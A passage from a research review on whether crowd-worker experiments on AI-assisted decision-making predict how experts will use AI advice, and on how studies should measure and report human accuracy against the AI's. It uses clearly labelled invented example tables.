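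The earlier results suggest why. Reasoning and verdicts had raised accuracy by about 15 points on the 60% of these sentences that the AI got right and lowered it by about 16 points on the rest, for a small net gain of about 2.5 points. As people improve, a gain like this can turn into a loss, just as the persuasive explanation helped the invented novices but harmed the experts.

Practice may not be the only reason the raters improved. Jain and colleagues didn't randomly assign raters to get more practice, and better raters may have been more likely to return. Some may also have seen the same sentences before.

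Greater effort by raters also seems to have made help less useful. In a separate test, the researchers offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were at least 80% accurate. On the sentences the AI got wrong, unaided raters were 67.1% accurate with the bonus and 61.4% without it. With the bonus, quotations did not significantly help raters, but reasoning and verdicts still caused over-reliance.

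Experts may therefore gain less than novices from the same help, and verdicts may harm them more. The best volunteers in the blood-vessel study also gained nothing from AI advice. But experts might be better at rejecting wrong verdicts, as experienced radiologists were with mammograms, in which case the harm would be smaller than these results suggest.

The third wave can't settle whether lay raters can stand in for experts, because its raters had practised the task but were not trained fact-checkers. Someone who repeats the task may mainly learn its rules, such as marking a sentence inaccurate if no source supports it. Training could also teach a person which sources to distrust and how to recognise a misleading quotation. The study treated trained fact-checkers' answers as correct, but it didn't measure how accurate they would be individually or whether the AI would help them.

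### Oversight studies with experts

Few recent oversight experiments have experts as participants. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software. People who can't program describe what they want, and an AI writes the requirements. The researchers aim to bring the results close to what expert supervision would achieve, so experts are again the standard for success rather than the participants.

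*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes a series of workshops in which groups of domain experts oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most of them began by grading every test themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. This used up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, and participants disliked it. Some also gave special attention to tests with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse.

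The workshops didn't measure accuracy, but they show a way of checking the AI that lay people often can't use. Someone who can grade a test can redo the AI's grading and look for differences. This is a strong check while the expert is the better grader, but once the AI is better, a difference is more likely to be the expert's mistake. Experts would then be closer to the position of lay raters, though they would still know more about the subject.

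In some fields, some experts are already weaker than an AI, so researchers don't need lay people to stand in for them. For example, most of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment were less accurate than the AI. Their results are more direct evidence about professionals than those of any crowd experiment, although reading an X-ray is very different from checking a long answer or a computer program.

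Researchers also don't know how well any of these methods will work as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four games, including debate and finding hidden flaws in code. In all four, oversight became less successful as the supervised system became stronger. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is also no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production, so researchers can't yet compare lay raters' results with a record of experts doing the job.

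## When can a crowd result be carried over to experts?

A crowd result is more likely to hold for experts when it describes how people react to advice than when it describes how much they gain from it, because the gain depends on how skilled people are relative to the AI. Researchers can partly correct for the difference in skill if some of their crowd workers are as skilled as the experts. It is much harder to correct for what experts know about a case, what they are accountable for and how long they have used the tool.

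### What crowd studies do well

Crowd studies are a cheap way to find out whether an idea works at all. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) wanted to help people decide on each case whether they or the AI were more likely to be right. The researchers chose the task of predicting incomes from census records because it needs little expertise. Participants judged 20 cases alone, and software turned their answers into simple rules, which the participants could then correct. The software used these rules to estimate how often each person would be right on similar cases.

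In a test with 30 Prolific users, this method identified who was right in 76.4% of the cases where only the person or only the AI was right, compared with 66.7% for the AI's confidence score alone. In the main experiment, with 293 people, those who got help based on both estimates relied on the AI more appropriately than those who saw only the AI's confidence, especially when the AI was wrong.

Trying several untested interfaces on doctors would have been expensive. The crowd result is a good reason to test the idea on doctors, but the method may need to change. Someone who sees five facts about a person can write down much of their own reasoning as rules, while a radiologist looking at a scan probably can't. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends heavily on how well the rules match people's real decisions.

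Crowd workers are also good at some tasks without training. Researchers studying people who outperform an AI may find them more easily among crowd workers than among clinicians. The crowd workers classifying birds were 8 points more accurate than their AI, whereas most of the radiologists reading chest X-rays were less accurate than theirs.

If crowd workers aren't good enough at a task, researchers can train them to a set standard before introducing the AI. For example, to imitate experts who are 5 points more accurate than an AI, researchers could train workers on a simpler task until they are 5 points more accurate than the AI on that task. Practice can help considerably, as it seems to have done for the fact-checking raters who came back for more work. But training workers to a set accuracy doesn't make them perform like experts in other respects. After an hour of practice, they may have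 learned the common cases and still miss the rare ones that a specialist has seen before.

### When the users are members of the public

For a tool meant for the public, lay people are the right participants. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 Prolific users in the UK and matched each group to the country's adult population. Participants read descriptions of everyday medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache, then named possible conditions and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Doctors had already agreed on the right level of care, and other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

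Three groups had to consult a language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

Given the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that somewhat under half of its answers included one.

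The conversations show where the models' advantage was lost:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named a relevant condition when given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants often left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants weren't much better at picking out the relevant ones, as 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were relevant.

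Unlike in most studies of AI advice, the AI in Bean and colleagues' study received only what the participant typed, not the case itself. Its accuracy when given the full description therefore overstated the quality of the advice people received. A doctor would know which symptoms to mention and might avoid this problem. But Bean and colleagues cite research in which language models did not improve doctors' clinical reasoning, so doctors may fail to benefit for other reasons.

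Even with the right participants, the experiment differed from real life because people read about symptoms without feeling pain or fear, and they used models from 2024. Newer models may do better on their own, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people using them would. Testing with simulated patients wouldn't have answered this, because when the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, it named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

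### What differs besides skill

A crowd worker and an expert who are equally accurate may still use advice differently, partly because experts often know things that aren't in the case file. A doctor can see that a patient is struggling to breathe, while a crowd worker usually sees the same few facts as the AI, or fewer. Crowd workers therefore have less reason to disagree with the AI and are less likely to be right when they do, so crowd studies probably underestimate what experts can add. The radiologists gained only a little from the patient's history, but they had only a few written notes, and a doctor learns much more by examining someone.

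Professionals also face higher stakes. A crowd worker who makes a mistake may lose a few cents, while a professional may harm someone and have to explain the decision to a patient, an employer or a court. This could make professionals check advice more carefully, or follow it because it protects them from blame. Just before an election, bail judges became more likely to follow recommendations to detain people, so accountability can increase reliance on advice without improving people's ability to judge it.

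Researchers often use pay to imitate these stakes. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers, published up to November 2023. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus, most often for accuracy, and 8 did not mention incentives. Researchers rarely explained how they chose the amounts. Some said bonuses made their experiments more realistic, but only 12 papers discussed how incentives might have affected the results.

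The few experiments that varied incentives had mixed results. One found that rewards affected over-reliance, while another found that the amount at stake did not affect people's trust in a model within the limited range it tested. Kaur and colleagues point out that these experiments used different tasks and measured different things. A bonus also rewards only what the researchers choose to score. A worker paid for each right answer has no reason to worry more about a missed cancer than a false alarm, unless the researchers pay more for catching the cancer.

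Crowd workers may also spend little time on each case. The workers predicting re-arrest took a median of 10 seconds per profile, which leaves little time to read an explanation. Experts may have much longer, but a doctor in a crowded emergency department may not. An explanation that takes 30 seconds to understand could therefore fail in a crowd study but help in a quiet clinic. It could also help volunteers who take their time but fail in a busy hospital.

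Finally, most participants have never used the AI before the experiment. A professional who has used a tool for a year may know where it tends to fail, or may have stopped checking it after hundreds of right answers. Previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists benefited from advice, but using other tools may not teach people much about a new one.

These differences could make a crowd result too high or too low, so researchers can't correct for them just by assuming a smaller effect among experts.

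### Crowd workers who ask a chatbot

Crowd workers may also use a language model without telling the researchers. If people in the group that gets no AI advice do this, their scores no longer measure unaided human accuracy.

The best evidence on how often crowd workers use ChatGPT to help with studies comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with the times when they took part in studies on Prolific. The records covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT for help with at least one study, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 21 workers accounted for 64% of those.

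About half of the affected submissions included choices, ratings or exact answers, so AI use can affect decision studies too. Banning AI may not prevent its use. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 submissions in which workers had used ChatGPT despite clear instructions not to, and the workers were paid for all of them. The true rate of AI use could be higher than 1%, because most of the workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't observe. It could also be lower, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

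Rates in individual studies can be much higher. In July 2023, about a third of Prolific workers who summarised scientific abstracts probably used a language model, according to *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). Rates can also differ by platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran the same short survey on two platforms in mid-2025, with about 50 people on each. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using AI. They based this on copying and pasting and on participants' own reports, so they couldn't be certain about any individual.

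If participants copy answers from a chatbot, a study could overestimate human accuracy. Suppose people are 60% accurate on a task, the AI under study is 75% accurate, and a chatbot would be 90% accurate. If 1% of participants copied all their answers from the chatbot, measured human accuracy would be 60.3%, close to the true figure. If 84% did, it would be about 85%, and people would seem more accurate than the AI when they are actually 15 points less accurate.

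But heavy chatbot use could also lower the scores. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice question that leading chatbots answer correctly. Of the suspected AI users, 67.4% got it right, compared with 90.9% of the other participants. The suspected AI users may have used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

The early Mechanical Turk experiments on AI advice predate ChatGPT, so participants couldn't have used it, but they could still look things up. Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023, *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement*) piloted a bird-identification experiment online. Some participants seemed to answer at random, and others may have searched Google to check the AI's suggestions, so the researchers ran the final study in person with 28 people from their university community.

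### When the task is only a stand-in

Changing the task can reverse a result even among the same kind of people. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, using a simulated AI that judged whether a meal's fat content was above a certain level. The AI explained its answers with either photos of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

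In one experiment, 183 Mechanical Turk workers did a proxy task, a simpler task used in place of the real decision. They saw the true fat content and the AI's explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other experiment, 102 workers judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with explanations.

| | Proxy task | Real decision |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people preferred | Photos (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
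| Explanation that most people trusted more | Photos (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Accuracy with photos when the AI made a mistake | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy with ingredients when the AI made a mistake | 41% | 48% |

A researcher who ran only the proxy task would have concluded that people prefer photos and that the type of explanation doesn't affect accuracy. Both conclusions would have been wrong for the real decision. People making the real decision preferred the ingredients but caught more of the AI's mistakes with the photos, so asking them which version they preferred would also have been misleading.

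Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the proxy task forced people to study the explanations, whereas people making the real decision could skip them. A follow-up with 11 people fits this idea. They made the real decision while describing their thoughts aloud, which may have made them think harder about the explanations, and 8 of them preferred the photos, as in the proxy task.

All the participants in the two main experiments were crowd workers, so we can't tell from the results how dietitians would behave. But the results do show that matching participants' skill to experts' isn't enough to carry a result over to experts if the participants aren't making the same decision experts make.

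### Reweighting a crowd by skill

If a crowd study uses the right task and includes people at several skill levels, researchers can use it to estimate how much AI advice changes experts' accuracy. They measure the change at each skill level, then average the changes, weighting each level by the share of experts at that level. This is called reweighting.

In this invented example, advice helps people who are less accurate than the AI, barely affects those close to its level and slightly harms those above it:

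| | Below the AI | Near the AI | Above the AI | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy with advice | +15 points | +1 point | −2 points | |
| Share of the crowd | 70% | 20% | 10% | +10.5 points |
| Share of the experts | 10% | 30% | 60% | +0.6 points |

The crowd's average is 0.7 × 15 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 10.5 points. With the experts' shares, the average is 0.1 × 15 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.6 points. People at each level respond to advice the same way in both calculations, but nearly all the benefit disappears because few experts are less accurate than the AI.

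The method assumes that the crowd includes enough people from each skill group. Suppose the crowd in the example has 200 members, and individual changes within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average gain would run from about 9.1 to 11.9 points for the crowd but from about −2.2 to +3.4 for the experts, so the study couldn't show whether advice helps experts. The estimate for experts is less precise because 60% of it depends on just 20 people.

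The Stall Catchers study has the same weakness. Its low, middle and high performers improved by about 16, 6 and 0 points. Weighting these groups by their shares among the invented experts would lower the average gain from about 8 points to 3.4, but the nine high performers would receive 60% of the weight.

Reweighting is impossible if a skill group is missing from the sample. In the bird study by Gomez and colleagues, participants named an average of 0.79 of five birds in a test beforehand. The AI was wrong in 37% of the 672 trials that followed, but participants answered "No" to its suggestion only 5 times. They chose "Not sure" 371 times. These results can't be reweighted to predict how ornithologists would behave, because no one in the study had anything like their knowledge.

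Reweighting also assumes that skill captures every relevant difference between the crowd and the experts. In the brain-scan experiment, inexperienced and very experienced readers were equally accurate without AI, so reweighting by accuracy would predict the same result for both groups. But the AI's false alarms misled only the inexperienced readers.

In the invented example, the 60% of experts who outperform the AI might be better than equally accurate crowd workers at spotting its mistakes. If advice raised these experts' accuracy by 3 points instead of lowering it by 2, experts overall would gain an average of 3.6 points. If these experts were short of time and advice lowered their accuracy by 5 points, experts overall would lose an average of 1.2 points. Researchers couldn't predict from the crowd data which of these to expect, so they would need to test at least some experts.

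Broad skill groups can also hide differences between crowd workers and experts. In the top group, crowd workers might be 3 points better than the AI and experts 15 points better, so the AI would have far fewer of the experts' mistakes to correct.

### Which claims are most likely to carry over

The evidence from crowds and professionals suggests a rough order, from the claims most likely to hold for experts to those least likely:

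1. A person and an AI that make the same mistakes can't correct each other. This follows from arithmetic, so it is true of anyone, although researchers have to measure again how often experts and the AI are both wrong.
2. People accept some wrong advice. Crowd workers and doctors both do this, but how often varies too much between studies for a crowd to predict the rate among experts.
3. The way an interface presents advice affects decisions. The order of the buttons changed the accuracy of both dermatologists and primary-care doctors, so training doesn't remove such effects, though it may change their size.
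4. People who are less accurate than an AI improve with its advice but don't reach its level. This is common because even indiscriminate reliance on a better AI raises accuracy. But the radiologists did not improve on average, and neither did the members of the public who asked chatbots about medical problems.
5. One kind of explanation is better than another. The best kind can change with people's skill, as it did when the fact-checking raters gained practice.
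6. Advice improves accuracy by a certain number of points. This depends directly on the mix of skill, so it is unlikely to hold for experts without reweighting, and reweighting may fail.
7. People trust or prefer one version of an AI. These opinions reversed between two tasks even among crowd workers, and they may not match what people do. Radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI but relied on it about as much.
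8. People add nothing to an AI, so it should decide alone. Crowd studies usually leave out the examination, the conversation and the other aims that give an expert good reasons to disagree with the AI, so they are least able to support this claim.

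## How should an experiment measure and report the human's profile against the AI's?

An experiment should measure how accurate people and the AI each are on the same cases, then show how the effect of advice depends on the gap between them. A protocol for doing this has eight steps:

1. Fix the AI. Record its version, settings and instructions, and save its answer to every case before the experiment starts.
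2. Score the people and the AI on the same cases.
3. Ask people for an answer and a confidence rating on each case before they see any advice.
4. Fill in the four-cell table of who was right.
5. Report false positives and false negatives separately, for the people and for the AI, and compare each party's confidence with its accuracy.
6. Recruit people below, near and above the AI's level.
7. Estimate the effect of advice at each size of accuracy gap.
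8. Name the people who will use the AI in practice, and give any existing measurements of their profile.

### The same AI and the same cases

A language model can give different answers to the same question, and its maker can update it partway through an experiment. If participants see saved answers, they all get the same advice, and other researchers can check which answers were right.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) gave each participant 20 random cases from a pool of 46, so the AI's accuracy varied between participants. If an AI were right on 36 of the 46, most participants would see it get between 13 and 18 of their 20 cases right. A participant who drew easy cases could then score above the AI's average for the whole pool without being better than the AI. An experiment should therefore measure the gap between each participant's accuracy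 and the AI's on the same cases.

Sharing cases also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a person and an AI are both 80% accurate and disagree on a fifth of cases. With 30 cases each, the margin of error on the gap is about 20 points either way if they judge different cases, and 16 if they judge the same ones. (All margins here are for 95% confidence.)

Excluding inattentive participants can distort the unaided score. One study in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) excluded 209 of 551 people, mostly for failing attention checks. The three groups with AI support lost 66 people in total, so the group without it must have lost 143. If the people left in that group were unusually careful, the study would understate the benefit of advice. Researchers should report exclusions for each group.

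### Error types and confidence

The AI's mix of errors can depend on the researchers' choices. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged tutors' responses with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The AI gave three false negatives and one false positive in each set of 20 responses. Because the researchers reported both numbers, readers can see that the study gives little evidence of how any one person handles false positives. The researchers also put no AI errors in the first five cases of a set, to keep participants from losing confidence in the AI. Participants might have relied on it less if the errors had come in a random order.

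An AI's accuracy doesn't measure how useful its confidence is. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used four purpose-built assistants that were all right 66% of the time on a dot-counting task. One was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, while another's confidence almost perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Reporting only accuracy would hide this difference.

### How many cases does each person need?

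*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice and found a median of 28 decisions per person. That is too few to measure one person's skill. Someone who gets 24 of 30 cases right has scored 80%, but the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the score can't show whether that person is better or worse than an AI that is 85% accurate. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 250 cases.

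Measuring how someone handles disagreement with the AI is harder still. If the human is right and the AI is wrong on 9% of cases, a set of 30 will contain 2.7 such cases on average. With three such cases, a person's RSR can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Pooling 100 people gives about 270 decisions, enough to estimate the group's RSR to within roughly 6 percentage points if the decisions are independent.

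More participants can't make up for too little variety in the cases, though. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) planned to recruit 250 clinicians but measured the effect of wrong advice on just three cases. A sample that large could show precisely how clinicians respond to those three cases, but not whether other wrong advice would mislead them as often.

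Researchers who include extra cases where the AI is wrong should weight the results to match how often such cases occur in practice. But weighting can't correct for participants trusting the AI less when it is wrong more often.

### Why low scorers seem to improve

Grouping people by their scores on a short test can make advice appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose 200 people, each with a true accuracy of 70%, take a test of 20 cases. By luck alone, about 46 of them will score 60% or less, and about 47 will score 80% or more. Suppose researchers then label these groups "low" and "high" performers and give everyone a useless AI that they all ignore.

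| | Test used for grouping | New cases, no advice | New cases, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low performers" | 56% | 70% | 70% |
| "High performers" | 83% | 70% | 70% |

People with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average next time, an effect called regression to the mean. A researcher who compared the first and last columns would therefore wrongly conclude that the AI helped weak performers by 14 points and harmed strong ones by 13. To avoid this error, researchers should use one set of cases to group people and separate sets to measure their accuracy with and without advice. The last two columns then correctly show no effect. Researchers should also vary whether people work with or without advice first, so that practice doesn't look like a benefit of advice.

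Excluding people for low scores can cause a similar problem. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) dropped ten people who scored below 50% on a fact-checking task. Some of them may just have been unlucky, and removing them makes the rest look slightly more skilled than the people recruited. Removing ten people out of more than 300 makes little difference, but a stricter cut-off could have a larger effect.

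### The effect of advice at each gap

Sorting people into groups also discards information, since someone 1 point below the AI and someone 20 points below it may end up in the same group. Researchers can instead plot each person's change in accuracy against their accuracy gap and fit a line. An invented example is:

**change in accuracy = 3 − 0.4 × accuracy gap**

Someone 10 points less accurate than the AI would gain 7 points, and someone level with it would gain 3. The gain would fall to zero for someone 7.5 points more accurate than the AI. Researchers should show the individual results along with the line, because the real relationship may be curved.

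Using separate cases to measure skill prevents a false slope, but it can hide a real one. With 30 cases per person, luck adds noise to the scores with a standard deviation of about 7 points. If people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, a true slope of −0.4 will be estimated at about −0.2. This may have hidden a real slope among the radiologists reading chest X-rays.

Researchers can also vary the gap by randomly assigning people to a stronger or weaker AI, as Loconte and colleagues did. Random assignment keeps the two groups alike, so any difference in their results comes from the AI. Comparing people of different skill levels gives weaker evidence about the gap itself, because skilled people may also be better at recognising wrong advice. But a study meant to predict what experts will do has to include any such difference in recognising wrong advice, so ideally it would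 vary both the people and the AI.

### One person or a majority vote?

Comparing an AI with individuals can give a different result from comparing it with their majority vote. If three people are each 70% accurate and make independent errors, their majority vote will be right 78.4% of the time. An AI that is 75% accurate would be more accurate than each person but less accurate than the vote.

If one person with this AI's advice is 77% accurate, the pair achieves complementarity against the individual baseline but is less accurate than the vote. A clinic with one doctor on duty needs the individual baseline, because that doctor can't consult two others on every case. A company that could pay three people to check each case also needs the vote baseline. Researchers should report both baselines, along with the number of voters and how often the voters made the same mistakes.

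### Following the AI too often, or on the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, measures how much people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by following it on the wrong cases. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, and always chooses the answer more likely to be right.

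In an invented example, a person and an AI judge 100 X-rays. They agree on 60 of them and are right on 55 of those. They disagree on the other 40:

| | Number | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear X-rays | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Blurred X-rays | 20 | 7 | 13 |

Alone, the person gets 70 right and the AI gets 80. The baseline is the better score, 80. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on clear X-rays and the person on blurred ones, and gets 86 right (55 + 18 + 13). This is the benchmark, so combining the two answers could get at most 6 more right than the baseline.

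Suppose the real person follows the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements and gets 79 right. The ideal decision-maker would follow it in only 20. Someone who had to follow it 30 times, but chose the best 30, would follow it on all the clear X-rays and half of the blurred ones, and get 83 right on average. The real person therefore loses 3 right answers (86 − 83) by following the AI too often, which the researchers call reliance loss, and another 4 (83 − 79) by following it on the wrong X-rays, which they call discrimination loss. They report each as a share of the possible gain, here 3/6 and 4/6.

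The researchers applied this method to three crowd experiments. In Bansal and colleagues' law-school test, people followed the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, even the ideal decision-maker did only slightly better than the AI alone, so participants had little chance of achieving complementarity.

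The third was Fogliato and colleagues' re-arrest experiment, where accuracy was similar whether or not people answered before seeing the risk score. People who answered first had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss, which a comparison of accuracy alone would not have shown.

The benchmark can be too high when every case is unique, because the simplest calculation treats the ideal decision-maker as knowing which answer turned out to be right. In the X-ray example, the benchmark would be 95, although nobody could choose that well from the images. Grouping similar cases gives a lower, more cautious estimate, and researchers should report both estimates. The method also requires people's first answers. It covers only choices between the person's answer and the AI's, so it doesn't suit numerical estimates that can fall between the two.

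### How much does the AI add to what people know?

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an AI can add to a person's own judgment, which the AI's accuracy doesn't show. It estimates how well an ideal decision-maker could do with only the human's answers, then with the AI's answers as well. The difference is the value of the information the AI adds.

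They tested the idea with 421 Prolific users, who estimated house prices with one of two AIs. The AIs were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. The first used two facts about each house that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. The second used only facts that people understood. The researchers calculated that the first AI could add more than twice as much as the second to what people already knew.

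The first AI reduced people's errors only slightly more than the second (6.2 percentage points compared with 6.0). The difference was larger (6.9 compared with 5.3) when an explanation highlighted where the AI had information that people lacked. The researchers built this advantage into the experiment, so the result demonstrates the method but doesn't show how often real AIs differ in this way.

They also reanalysed an experiment on deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information about which videos were fake, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. The judgments of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, so they didn't use much of the information in those predictions.

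### Testing whether experts know something the AI doesn't

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, look at the same question from the expert's side. Their test finds pairs of cases with identical inputs to an algorithm and checks whether swapping the expert's two decisions would make them better or worse. If the expert knows nothing beyond those inputs, swapping should improve the decisions about as often as it worsens them.

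The researchers used records of 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. A standard score rates the risk from nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers counted an admission as right if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as right if the patient neither died nor came back to hospital within that time.

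The doctors were right 55% of the time, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. But the rule would have missed 27% of the patients who needed to be in hospital, compared with about 1% for the doctors. The doctors admitted 86% of all patients, apparently to avoid sending a sick person home.

The researchers then compared 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair changes how many were correct only if the doctors admitted just one of the two patients and just one needed to be in hospital. This was true of 44 pairs, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand, so the doctors must have known something that the nine facts left out. For example, they may have known whether a patient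 was taking blood thinners, which the score doesn't include.

Researchers studying AI advice could run this test on people's unaided answers by pairing cases for which the AI gave the same prediction. A positive result means that people have something to add, but not that they will add it successfully once they see the advice. The test is hard to use with images because two X-rays are almost never identical. It also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, which may be wrong if hospital admission prevents a death. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose decisions are meant to change what happens to students.

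### Repeated use of the same AI

People may use an AI differently after months of practice. In their review, Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of the 274 trials examined how the effect of advice changed with repeated use. (They used an AI tool to search and screen the papers, then checked the extracted data by hand.) They recommend measuring four effects, illustrated here with invented accuracies in the tenth week of a trial:

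| Doctors' access to the AI | Accuracy in week 10 |
|---|---|
| Never | 80% |
| For the first time in week 10 | 84% |
| Every week | 82% |
| Every week until week 10, then none | 77% |

- The immediate effect is +4 points, the benefit to someone who gets the AI for the first time.
- The habituation effect is −2 points, the difference between long-term and first-time users.
- The global effect is +2 points, the sum of the first two. It compares always having the AI with never having it.
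- The skilling effect is −3 points. Doctors who lose the AI do worse than those who never had it, which suggests that they have lost some skill.

A study of first-time users would report the 4 points and miss the other three effects.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to measure all four. Researchers randomly assign some people to have the AI throughout and some never to have it. Others start without it and get it at different times, or start with it and lose it at different times.

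A simpler design assigns each person either to have the AI throughout or never to have it. This gives an unbiased estimate of the global effect with fewer people, but it can't separate out the other three effects. A small study could still measure the skilling effect once, by taking the AI away in a final round and comparing the two groups.

Another common design decides at random, case by case, whether a person sees advice. The Dane County bail trial worked this way. But people carry habits from cases with advice into later ones, and they gain less experience with the AI than they would in full use. Suppose constant use of an AI that is 85% accurate would make people agree with it 20 percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong. In Wang and Baiocchi's simplest model, this habit would raise accuracy by 14 points. If people saw advice on only half of their cases, the habit would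 be half as strong, and a long trial would underestimate the benefit by 7 points. An earlier analysis of the bail trial found no sign of such carry-over, but the test may have been too weak to detect it.

The stepped design needs many people. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing over-reliance, it estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case assignment only if the trial had more than about 175 people when habits were strong, or more than about 3,700 when they were weak. The median trial in their review had 89. Few studies of doctors could recruit enough people, so most would do better to assign each person to one condition and report results for each round. All of these designs assume that the AI stays the same throughout.

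### When a new AI replaces the old one

A profile describes people relative to one AI, so it goes out of date when the AI changes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats each generation of AI as a different source of information, whose usefulness depends on what it adds to the human's. A more accurate AI can therefore be a less useful adviser. In this invented example, a person who is 80% accurate alone works with an older AI and then a newer one, with a RAIR of 0.6 and an RSR of 0.8 each time:

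| | Older AI | Newer AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 85% |
| Both right | 60% | 77% |
| Only the human right | 20% | 3% |
| Only the AI right | 15% | 8% |
| Both wrong | 5% | 12% |
| Human with advice | 85% | 84.2% |

The newer AI is 10 points more accurate than the older one, but it makes mostly the same mistakes as the person. The person does slightly worse with the newer AI's advice than with the older AI's, and worse than the newer AI does alone.

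People's unaided answers don't depend on the AI, so researchers can run a new version of the AI on the saved cases and fill in a new four-cell table without recruiting anyone. They do need new participants to find out how people respond to the new version's advice, because RAIR and RSR may change too.

### A completed report

The tables below report an invented study for a hospital that is considering an AI to detect wrist fractures.

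| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI | Version 2.1, with settings and all answers saved before the study |
| Target users | The hospital's emergency doctors |
| Cases | 40 X-rays to measure skill, then 100 others for the main results |
| Mix of cases | Half show a fracture, compared with one in five at the hospital |
| Procedure | First answer and confidence, then the AI's verdict, then a final answer |
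| AI alone | 85% accurate, with 10% false negatives and 20% false positives |
| Experience with the AI | One session, so no evidence about long-term use |

| | Crowd workers | Emergency doctors |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed (recruited) | 150 (171) | 40 (42) |
| Accuracy alone | 70% | 88% |
| Accuracy gap | −15 points | +3 points |
| False negatives alone | 40% | 8% |
| False positives alone | 20% | 16% |
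| Average confidence alone | 78% | 86% |
| Both right | 64% | 77% |
| Only the human right | 6% | 11% |
| Only the AI right | 21% | 8% |
| Both wrong | 9% | 4% |
| RAIR | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| RSR | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy with advice | 79.6% | 89.8% |
| Change (95% interval) | +9.6 (8.7 to 10.5) | +1.8 (0.8 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark (always choosing the right answer when the two disagree) | 91% | 96% |
| Reliance loss | 5.4 points | 1.8 points |
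| Discrimination loss | 6.0 points | 4.4 points |
| Estimated change for someone level with the AI | +2 (−1 to +5) | +3 (+2 to +4) |

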